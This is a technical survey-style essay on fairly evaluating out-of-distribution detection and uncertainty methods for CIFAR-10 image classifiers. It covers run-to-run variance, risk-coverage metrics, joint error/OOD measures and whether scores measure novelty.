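None of the four papers includes RegMixup or tests DDU on CIFAR-10. The two with positive detection margins, MoDEX and DAPPr, leave out nearest neighbours. In the one paper that includes it, nearest neighbours outperforms the new method. That doesn't show that MoDEX or DAPPr would also do worse, but their claims to be state of the art hold only among methods of their own family.

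On SVHN, MoDEX beat an ensemble of five by 6.8 points of AUPR, but on CIFAR-100 the two were 0.13 points apart. DAPPr beat the ensemble it was compared with by 4.8 points on SVHN and lost to it by 0.5 on CIFAR-100. Ni and colleagues also trained an ensemble of DAPPr networks, which reached 94.7% on SVHN and 91.5% on CIFAR-100, better than either a single DAPPr network or the baseline ensemble. A single-pass method can therefore be a useful part of an ensemble, as well as a substitute that needs less compute.

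Both methods gained more when the training classes had very unequal sizes. When the rarest CIFAR-10 class had 1% as many training images as the most common, AUPR on SVHN was 62.6% for F-EDL, 64.8% for DAPPr and 72.1% for MoDEX.

### Why figures don't carry over between papers

Filling the gaps in these tables with published results can make the comparison misleading, because scores for the same ordinary model differ between papers. The DDU and RegMixup papers, the two most detailed references, both trained an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN. The AUROC was 94.44% for softmax entropy in the DDU paper and 96.00% for ordinary training in the RegMixup paper. This gap of 1.56 points is more than twice RegMixup's own gain of 0.72.

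The choice of score explains little of this difference. Pinto and colleagues mostly used the Dempster–Shafer score, which ranks inputs the same way as energy, and energy reached only 94.56% in the DDU paper. At least 1.4 points must come from something else, such as the training recipe. Comparing the DDU paper's baseline with the RegMixup paper's own result would give a gain of 2.28 points, three times the real gain.

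The problem is worse when the backbones differ. MoDEX has an AUROC of 94.0% on SVHN and 87.5% on CIFAR-100, so in a combined table it would rank below softmax entropy on the DDU paper's WideResNet (94.4% and 89.4%). The gap is more likely due to the network than the method, since switching from a VGG-16 to the WideResNet in the DDU paper raised softmax entropy's AUROC on SVHN by 8.7 points.

Evidential papers use the VGG-16 mainly because earlier ones did, but it is a weak classifier by current standards. The ensemble of five VGG-16s in *Courtroom Analogy* was 92.55% accurate, while the WideResNet ensembles in the DDU and RegMixup papers reached almost 97%. The VGG-16 ensemble's 84.8% on SVHN is an AUPR with in-distribution data as the positive class, so it can't be compared directly with the WideResNet ensembles' AUROCs of about 97.5%.

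Lower accuracy can reduce AUROC even when a score is no worse at recognising OOD images. AUROC is an average over ID images, and misclassified ones tend to have high uncertainty. Suppose a score ranks OOD images above correctly classified ID images 95% of the time, but above misclassified ones only 50% of the time. With these rates fixed, AUROC is 0.96 × 95 + 0.04 × 50 = 93.2% at 96% accuracy, 91.6% at 92.5% accuracy, and 88.9% at VOLTA's 86.4% accuracy.

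Using the same backbone and measure isn't enough to make two papers' results comparable. *Courtroom Analogy* and Ni and colleagues both use a VGG-16 and report AUPR with ID as the positive class. In each cell, the first figure is from *Courtroom Analogy* and the second is from Ni and colleagues.

| Baseline | Accuracy, % | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 90.16 / 82.84 | 78.40 / 51.39 | 85.39 / 45.57 |
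| DUQ | 89.33 / 88.79 | 80.23 / 86.62 | 84.75 / 85.28 |
| NatPN | 87.73 / 90.29 | 83.56 / 87.12 | 86.98 / 85.51 |
| EDL | 88.48 / 83.55 | 82.32 / 79.12 | 87.13 / 84.18 |
| Ensemble | 92.55 / 93.82 | 84.77 / 86.90 | 89.15 / 89.92 |

(NatPN, or Natural Posterior Network, is another method that bases its evidence on feature density.)

The two papers' scores for DUQ on SVHN differ by more than six points, and their scores for dropout differ by 27. In the second paper, dropout scores below 50% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than random and suggests a faulty or badly tuned baseline. DAPPr beats dropout by 40 points on SVHN in its own table, but it would beat the other paper's dropout score by only 13.

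Many of these rows are copied from earlier papers. *Courtroom Analogy* takes its main baseline results from two such papers, and Ni and colleagues take their evidential rows from one of the same two, which is why both report exactly the same figures for F-EDL. Copying saves computation and avoids the suspicion that someone trained a baseline carelessly, but the new method may then differ from the baselines in training details that nobody intended to test.

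### How much of a gap is chance

Repeated training runs give slightly different AUROCs, so a reported gap needs a margin of error. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results of Zhang and colleagues, nearest neighbours had a near-OOD AUROC of 90.64% with a standard deviation of 0.20, and relative Mahalanobis had 89.80% with a deviation of 0.28. Each figure averages three networks. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

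√(0.20²/3 + 0.28²/3) = 0.20

The gap is 0.84 points, with a 95% interval of ± 0.55, or roughly 0.3 to 1.4 points. This interval multiplies the standard error by about 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the true standard deviation. If the software divided by three instead of two when it computed the standard deviations, as some packages do by default, the interval widens to about 0.2 to 1.5. Nearest neighbours is ahead in both cases, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

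DAPPr's lead over F-EDL on SVHN is smaller than its standard error. The gap is 0.52 points, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.3, so five runs of each method give a standard error of 0.79. Reducing that to half the gap would take about 46 runs of each method. On CIFAR-100, DAPPr leads F-EDL by 1.02 points with standard deviations of only 0.3, so that result is much more reliable. Large standard deviations on SVHN are common in these tables, so small differences on that set deserve little weight.

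The nearest-neighbour calculation assumed independence, but both scores came from the same three trained networks. A network whose features suit one score may also suit the other, and subtracting one result from the other for each network cancels the variation they share. The table gives two invented sets of results that both reproduce the published averages and deviations exactly.

| Network | Nearest neighbours | Relative Mahalanobis, first case | Gap | Relative Mahalanobis, second case | Gap |
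|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.44 | 89.52 | 0.92 | 90.08 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 90.64 | 89.80 | 0.84 | 89.80 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 90.84 | 90.08 | 0.76 | 89.52 | 1.32 |

In the first case, the gaps barely vary, and their 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 1.0 points. In the second, each score does well on the networks where the other does poorly, and the interval runs from −0.4 to 2.0, which includes zero. The usual summary, an average and a standard deviation for each score, is the same in both cases. A paper that compares post-hoc scores should therefore publish the result for every network, or at least the average and standard deviation of the gaps.

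Pairing doesn't help in the same way when the methods train different networks. RegMixup and ordinary training start with the same weights if they share a random seed, but their different losses soon make those weights diverge, so comparing two training methods takes more runs.

These intervals cover only variation between training runs. They don't account for the choice of OOD images or the advantage a method gains when its developers try many versions and publish the best.

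### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following steps assume a new method that trains only on CIFAR-10 and outputs one uncertainty score per image.

1. Fix the recipe. Use one backbone, one number of epochs and one set of ordinary image augmentations for every method, and change only what a method requires. A ResNet-18 under the OpenOOD recipe is the cheapest choice. A WideResNet-28-10 lets readers check the baselines against the DDU and RegMixup papers.
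2. Check accuracy before looking at any OOD result. If the baseline falls well short of the accuracy others report for that network, repair the training first. If the new method is less accurate than the baseline, also compute the AUROC with only the ID images that each network classifies correctly, to see how much of the gap the errors explain.
3. Include one strong baseline of each kind, as listed in the table below.
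4. Tune everything on the same validation images, and let each method try a similar number of settings. Forty settings for the new method and the default for its rivals is not a fair contest, even if the test images stay untouched.
5. Train at least five networks per method. Compare post-hoc scores network by network, and give an interval for each gap.
6. Report cost alongside the AUROC: training time, memory and time per test image, all measured on the same hardware.

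| Kind of method | Baseline | Networks to train for five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier output | MSP | 5 |
| Distance in feature space | Nearest neighbours | None, uses the same 5 |
| Constrained features | DDU | 5 with spectral normalisation |
| Changed loss | LogitNorm | 5 |
| Mixed images | RegMixup | 5 |
| Several networks | Ensemble of five | 20 more ordinary ones |

Five runs of the new method bring the total to 45 networks. Training them all takes about four hours on one GPU, assuming about five minutes for a ResNet-18 (Jordan's figure) and 50% longer for RegMixup. Compute is therefore a weak excuse for copying old results on CIFAR-10 instead of retraining the baselines, though it is the usual one.

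The remaining experiment is to combine methods. RegMixup changes the training and nearest neighbours changes the score, so a researcher can use both. Four results are enough to start: ordinary training and RegMixup, each scored with MSP and with nearest neighbours. If the new method beats RegMixup with MSP but only equals RegMixup with nearest neighbours, it does no better than a combination of existing methods.

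This combination may do well, because Choi and colleagues found that plain mixup improved the nearest-neighbour score but worsened MSP, and Pinto and colleagues found that a density score on RegMixup's features was competitive on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours can also be applied to the features of MoDEX, DAPPr or HCM, which takes one pass through the training images. If that score beats the method's own, the new training has improved the features, but the new output layer isn't making full use of them.

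## Deciding what a good result shows

Even in a fair comparison on CIFAR-10, a clearly higher AUROC than every baseline does not by itself show that the classifier's predictions can be trusted, that the new method's score measures how novel an image is, or that the method will also outperform the baselines on other images. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

### Whether users can trust the predictions

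In selective prediction, a system accepts the predictions with the lowest uncertainty and passes the other images to a person. Coverage is the share of images it accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Suppose classifier A labels ten CIFAR-10 images and gets two wrong. When we sort the images from least to most uncertain, the mistakes are seventh and tenth.

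| Images accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10% to 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 2 | 20.0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all ten cut-offs, which is 5.8% for classifier A. A random order would average 20%, because the AURC of random scores equals the overall error rate, as *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) points out. The best order would put both mistakes last and give an AURC of 3.1%. *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023) separates this unavoidable 3.1% from the excess, which is 2.7 points.

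AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking. Suppose classifier B gets three of the ten images wrong but gives those three its lowest confidence scores. Its AUROC for detecting its own errors is 100%, compared with 87.5% for classifier A, but its AURC is 6.5%, so on average it accepts more errors than A does. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC for this reason. They found an example on CIFAR-10 with ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict confidence. ConfidNet ranked its errors better than Monte Carlo dropout did, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the lower AURC.

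*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports the number of errors at several levels of coverage for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy. The table shows how many wrong predictions on the 10,000 test images were accepted using each score.

| Score | 50% coverage | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8 | 43 | 98 | 283 | 708 |
| Feature distance | 48 | 157 | 269 | 461 | 708 |
| MSP, entropy and distance combined | 34 | 111 | 171 | 286 | 708 |

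Distance alone accepted six times as many errors as MSP at 50% coverage. Combining it with MSP and entropy in a logistic regression was also worse than using MSP alone. These results come from one training run, and the distance was measured to the centre of the predicted class without accounting for correlations between features. A nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score might do better. Still, the result agrees with Ramalho and Miranda's finding on ImageNet that neighbour distances detect errors less well than softmax confidence.

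The scores that detect OOD images best can therefore be poor at detecting errors. Jaeger and colleagues measured both kinds of detection on CIFAR-10. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, which can be read as errors per 1,000 accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage. In the last two columns, every accepted OOD image counts as an error, and the test excludes misclassified ID images.

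| Network and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | With SVHN | With Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MSP | 5.62 | 93.0 | 429 | 198 |
| Small convolutional network, maximum logit | 6.38 | 94.0 | 421 | 191 |
| Vision transformer, MSP | 0.95 | 9.77 | 404 | 208 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 1.48 | 16.0 | 410 | 185 |

On the convolutional network, maximum logit was better than MSP at detecting both OOD sets but worse at detecting the classifier's own errors, with a 14% higher AURC. On the transformer, Mahalanobis was 11% better than MSP with Tiny ImageNet but more than 50% worse on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The transformer's pretraining on ImageNet may have helped with Tiny ImageNet, whose classes come from ImageNet.

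Rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. If the frog logit is 20 above the other nine, the frog probability is only 0.00000002 below 1, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so all such images get the same score. For the transformer, Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding affected 82% of CIFAR-10 predictions and lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 94.9% to 85.9%. They recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit precision, and the precision is worth checking before reporting a win over MSP on a very confident network.

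A user who wants to rely on the accepted predictions can also set a target for their error rate. Gogulapati chose thresholds with 1,000 labelled images that the network had not trained on. A threshold on entropy accepted the predictions for 846 of them, and 15 (1.8%) were wrong. The upper confidence bound on the true error rate was 4.0%, after allowing for the 315 rules in the comparison, so the threshold met a target of 5%. On the test images, it accepted 84.8% of predictions, and 2.1% of those were wrong. The best threshold on distance that met the same target accepted only 62.0%. Like a guaranteed false alarm rate, the bound on the error rate holds only for new images from the same source.

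### Judging errors and OOD images together

A deployed classifier faces both problems at once. Li, Sha and colleagues, who proposed a separate score and threshold for each, also designed two measures for such a system. The first, DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring"), is

DS-F1 = max [2 × correct ID predictions accepted / (all images accepted + all ID images)]

where the maximum is over all pairs of thresholds. The second, DS-AURC, counts every accepted OOD image as an error and takes the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of ID coverage. Their networks trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K, and CIFAR-10 served only as a near-OOD set.

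CutMix had improved the detection of handwritten digits but made confidence less useful for finding errors. Ordinary training was better on these two joint measures, which settles the conflict. With MSP, it was also better on the full near-OOD tests, with a DS-AURC (times 1,000) of 202 compared with 258 for CutMix, and on the full far-OOD tests, with 368 compared with 427.

Adding a second score to MSP helped much more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. For the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, the best second score lowered DS-AURC by 15% and raised DS-F1 by 2.1 points on the far-OOD test, compared with 3% and 0.25 points on the near-OOD test. The largest far-OOD gain came from Gram, although its far-OOD AUROC by itself was only 71%, well below MSP's 79%. A weak detector can be a useful second filter if it catches images that MSP misses.

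The gain may also be partly an artefact of choosing the thresholds for both measures on the evaluation data. Adding a second score can never lower DS-F1, because the search can set that score's threshold low enough to accept everything. Even random numbers might appear to help slightly. Li, Sha and colleagues show how much this matters by choosing thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and then testing them on MNIST.

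| Score | F1, thresholds from validation images | F1, thresholds from test images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| MSP and ReAct | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair of scores beats MSP by 4.7 points with thresholds chosen on the test images, but by only 1.6 with thresholds chosen in advance on validation images. About two thirds of the apparent gain therefore depended on information that a user wouldn't have. This was a hard check, because the OOD images changed completely between validation and test. Anyone who reports DS-F1 should also report the result with validation thresholds.

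DS-F1, like precision, also depends on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a system accepts 850 of 1,000 ID images, classifies 800 of those correctly, and accepts 20% of OOD images. Its DS-F1 is 78% with 1,000 OOD images and 42% with 10,000. Comparing a near-OOD score with a far-OOD score is therefore of little use unless both tests have the same ratio of ID to OOD images.

Li, Sha and colleagues also propose a training recipe, SURE+, which builds on an earlier one called SURE. It combines four things:

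- RegMixup
- RegPixMix, an added loss on images mixed with texture pictures
- an optimiser that favours weights around which the loss changes little
- a running average of the weights, with recalculated normalisation statistics

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and scored with MSP. The error column is AURC times 1,000 on CIFAR-100 alone.

| Training | Accuracy, % | Errors, AURC | Near-OOD AUROC, % | Far-OOD AUROC, % |
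|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 61.6 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| RegMixup | 79.4 | 51.7 | 81.1 | 76.7 |
| SURE | 80.6 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 74.2 |
| SURE+ | 81.7 | 39.4 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

RegMixup and SURE improved the classifier's accuracy and error detection but made it worse at detecting far-OOD images, so better error detection doesn't imply better OOD detection. SURE+ improved all four figures, but its far-OOD gain over ordinary training depended on RegPixMix. Without it, the far-OOD AUROC was 77.2%, about two points below ordinary training. One of the four far-OOD sets is Textures, so training on texture pictures may have made that set easier. Separate results for each set would show whether the gain also holds for digits and scenes.

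### Whether the score measures novelty

A good AUROC shows that a score separated CIFAR-10 from certain other images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that it doesn't show the score measures novelty. Distance methods test whether an image's features are unlike those of the training images, and logit-based scores test whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. The goal of OOD detection is to determine whether the image comes from a different source, and training a network only to separate known classes doesn't require it to learn that.

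Their simplest experiments use CIFAR-10. In one, they trained a ResNet-18 on only three classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as OOD images. The network was 95% accurate, but the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. In another, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks, so no score based on that confidence could have told the two apart.

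These cases are extreme, because a network with two or three classes can ignore almost everything in an image, while one trained on all ten has to learn features that separate cats from dogs. But the ImageNet experiments show the same problems with 1,000 classes. When Li, Lu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images, MSP also accepted two thirds of the OOD images on average across 14 models and three OOD sets. ID images that show several objects had higher uncertainty than other ID images, and the logit scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

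Distance methods had a different weakness on ImageNet. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated the ID images from a particular OOD set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But finding those directions requires the OOD images, and directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which are designed to remove irrelevant directions using only ID data, did not match this improvement.

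Li, Lu and colleagues then consider the usual remedies.

Larger models reduce OOD detection errors but don't eliminate them. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1K, MSP wrongly accepted 83% of the OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. Even with DINOv2 features, a linear classifier trained to separate ID from OOD images had an AUROC more than five points below 100%. The paper reporting these results calls the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would find. If OOD features surrounded the ID features on all sides, a linear classifier would do little better than chance, but a distance score could work perfectly.

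Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the training set grows. More ID data doesn't make OOD images any more familiar, which is an argument for treating epistemic uncertainty and novelty as different things. In an experiment with a Laplace approximation on the last layer, detection did get worse with more ID data. The argument is convincing for a single linear layer, because enough data determines its weights. It is weaker for a deep ensemble, because ID data doesn't determine how a network behaves on other inputs. Several networks can agree on every CIFAR-10 image and still disagree about images of house numbers.

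**Outlier Exposure** improved detection on most of the OpenOOD sets for CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST, whose digits look very different from the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than ten percent on images with covariate shift, including CIFAR-10-C. Training a network to be uncertain about a wide range of images apparently made it worse at recognising unusual pictures of known classes. A paper whose method trains on outliers should therefore report accuracy on CIFAR-10-C as well as AUROC.

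### Why likelihood is not a measure of novelty either

Generative models can also fail to detect OOD images, although they seem to avoid the problem by learning, without class labels, how likely each image is under the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues cite several papers from 2018 and 2019 which found that these models can give OOD images higher likelihoods than ID images. In the best-known example, models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test photographs. A detector that flagged images with low likelihood would therefore flag more of the CIFAR-10 photographs than the SVHN images.

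Part of the cause is what the models learn. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that normalising flows fail because they learn correlations between nearby pixels rather than what the picture shows. House numbers often have large plain areas, where each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, which may explain their high likelihood. A newer type of generative model, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, also did badly at detecting Textures images. It could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy copies, although it had never trained on them.

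Even a perfect model of the ID data would not be enough. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is OOD are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)]

where π is the base rate of OOD images. A generative model of CIFAR-10 estimates only p(x | ID). The odds also depend on p(x | OOD), how likely the image is under the other source.

Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers instead of images. The ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID values gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, and flagging low likelihoods gives an AUROC of 85.5%. If the model wrongly places the centre at −100, higher values get lower likelihoods, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%, the best that any score can achieve here. The worse model of the ID data is the better detector because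 its centre happens to be misplaced in the direction away from the OOD values.

### When OOD detection is learnable

The training data can't supply p(x | OOD), so any detector that learns from ID images alone has to make assumptions. For example, Krizhevsky's definition of the CIFAR-10 "truck" class excludes pickups. Another dataset might include them, but in only one of every 10,000 truck photographs. About 61% of training sets with 5,000 truck photographs from that dataset would contain no pickups, and could be identical to a training set that excluded them on purpose. A detector should flag pickups if they were excluded and accept them if they were missing by chance. No method that learns from ID images alone can do both, because the training images could be the same in either case.

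The mistake would hardly affect accuracy on ID images, since pickups are so rare among them. But an OOD test could consist entirely of pickups, and the detector could fail on every one. So no method can guarantee good detection for every possible OOD source. Learning becomes possible when we restrict the sources, for example by assuming that OOD images always lie a certain distance from the training images in some feature space. DDU and nearest neighbours rely on such assumptions. If the ID and OOD sources overlap, as the two bell curves do, some errors remain even if we know both sources completely.

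If a detector is trained on examples from the actual OOD source, the task becomes ordinary classification. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this by training a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class labelled OOD. The network then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

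### When an imperfect proxy is enough

This experiment also suggests a reply to the paper's main argument. A score can be useful without measuring novelty, as long as it separates the images that a system will receive in use. Suppose a system sorts animal photographs, and the only other pictures it receives are scans of house numbers. If nearest neighbours has an AUROC of 96% on a fair sample of those scans, that is a good estimate of how well it will separate them from the animal photographs in use. Whether it detects novelty or only sharp digits matters only if the other pictures change.

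Li, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that current methods sometimes achieve reasonable benchmark results. They recommend pretraining on many classes, and say that an added OOD class can work if its examples represent the outliers expected in use. But they object that people often can't specify those outliers in advance, for example in autonomous driving.

A CIFAR-10 paper can show that a score detects house numbers or CIFAR-100 photographs, but an average over six OOD sets doesn't show that it would detect images from a seventh. To support a broader claim, an author could keep one or two OOD sets out of development entirely and test on them once, at the end. Those sets would still be only a sample of possible outliers, but nobody would have designed the method around them.

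### Whether the ranking holds on other images

Methods often rank differently on CIFAR-10 than on other images. ASH, for example, led OpenOOD's post-hoc methods on ImageNet-1K but did far worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. Jaeger and colleagues compared the same scores on CIFAR-10 and two datasets closer to real use, iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras) and CAMELYON-17 (tissue images from pathology). The table shows AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for detecting errors on ID images.

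| Score | CIFAR-10 | iWildCam | CAMELYON-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.62 | 62.3 | 10.1 |
| MSP with Monte Carlo dropout | 5.23 | 52.6 | 6.93 |
| DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence | 5.22 | 95.8 | 33.8 |
| ConfidNet | 5.32 | 143 | 5.04 |
| Deep Gamblers | 5.39 | 101 | 4.08 |

(Deep Gamblers changes the loss so that the network learns when to abstain.)

On CIFAR-10, all five scores are close together, and DeVries and Taylor's is narrowly the best. On tissue images, its AURC (lower is better) is more than three times that of MSP. ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers beat MSP on CIFAR-10 and tissue images but do much worse on wildlife photographs. Only dropout beats MSP on all three datasets, but it does worse than MSP on a second set of tissue images with a distribution shift (an AURC of 151 against 143).

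The rankings of OOD detection methods on CIFAR-10 didn't transfer reliably either. On the convolutional network, maximum logit beat MSP with all three OOD sets for CIFAR-10. But when Jaeger and colleagues held out 40% of the iWildCam classes and used them as OOD images, maximum logit had an AURC of 240 and MSP 217 (lower is better). On the transformer, Mahalanobis beat MSP with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set for CIFAR-10, but on iWildCam it had an AURC of 360 and MSP 267.

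These results date from 2022. Li, Sha and colleagues give newer evidence about training methods, from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a DINOv3 vision transformer that they fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The table shows AUROCs in percent, all computed with MSP.

| Training | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.7 | 90.6 |
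| RegMixup | 81.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| AugMix | 79.7 | 79.5 | 81.8 | 91.0 |
| PixMix | 79.9 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 90.0 |
| SURE+ | 82.1 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |

RegMixup was slightly better than ordinary training on near-OOD images with CIFAR-100 but worse with ImageNet-1K. PixMix, which mixes images with texture pictures but lacks SURE+'s other components, also went from better to worse on far-OOD images. SURE+ was the best method in every column. The comparison can't show what altered the ranking, because the network changed along with the images, and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K used a very low learning rate, which gave the training methods less opportunity to differ.

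RegMixup can improve OOD detection in one paper and worsen it in another, even when both train on the same images. Li, Sha and colleagues found that it made detection of far-OOD images worse with CIFAR-100, whereas Pinto and colleagues found that it raised a CIFAR-100 network's AUROC on SVHN by almost ten points. Pinto and colleagues used a WideResNet and mostly an energy-like score, while Li, Sha and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and MSP and averaged over four far-OOD sets.

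CIFAR-10 is therefore better for narrowing down a list of methods than for choosing among the last few. Testing those few on images from the intended application may take less data than people expect. In Gogulapati's experiment, 250 labelled images were enough to certify an MSP threshold that accepted 71% of the CIFAR-10 test images with a target error rate of 5%. No threshold on feature distance met the target with that few images. A harder task would need more labels, and the test should also include the kinds of OOD images the system is likely to receive.
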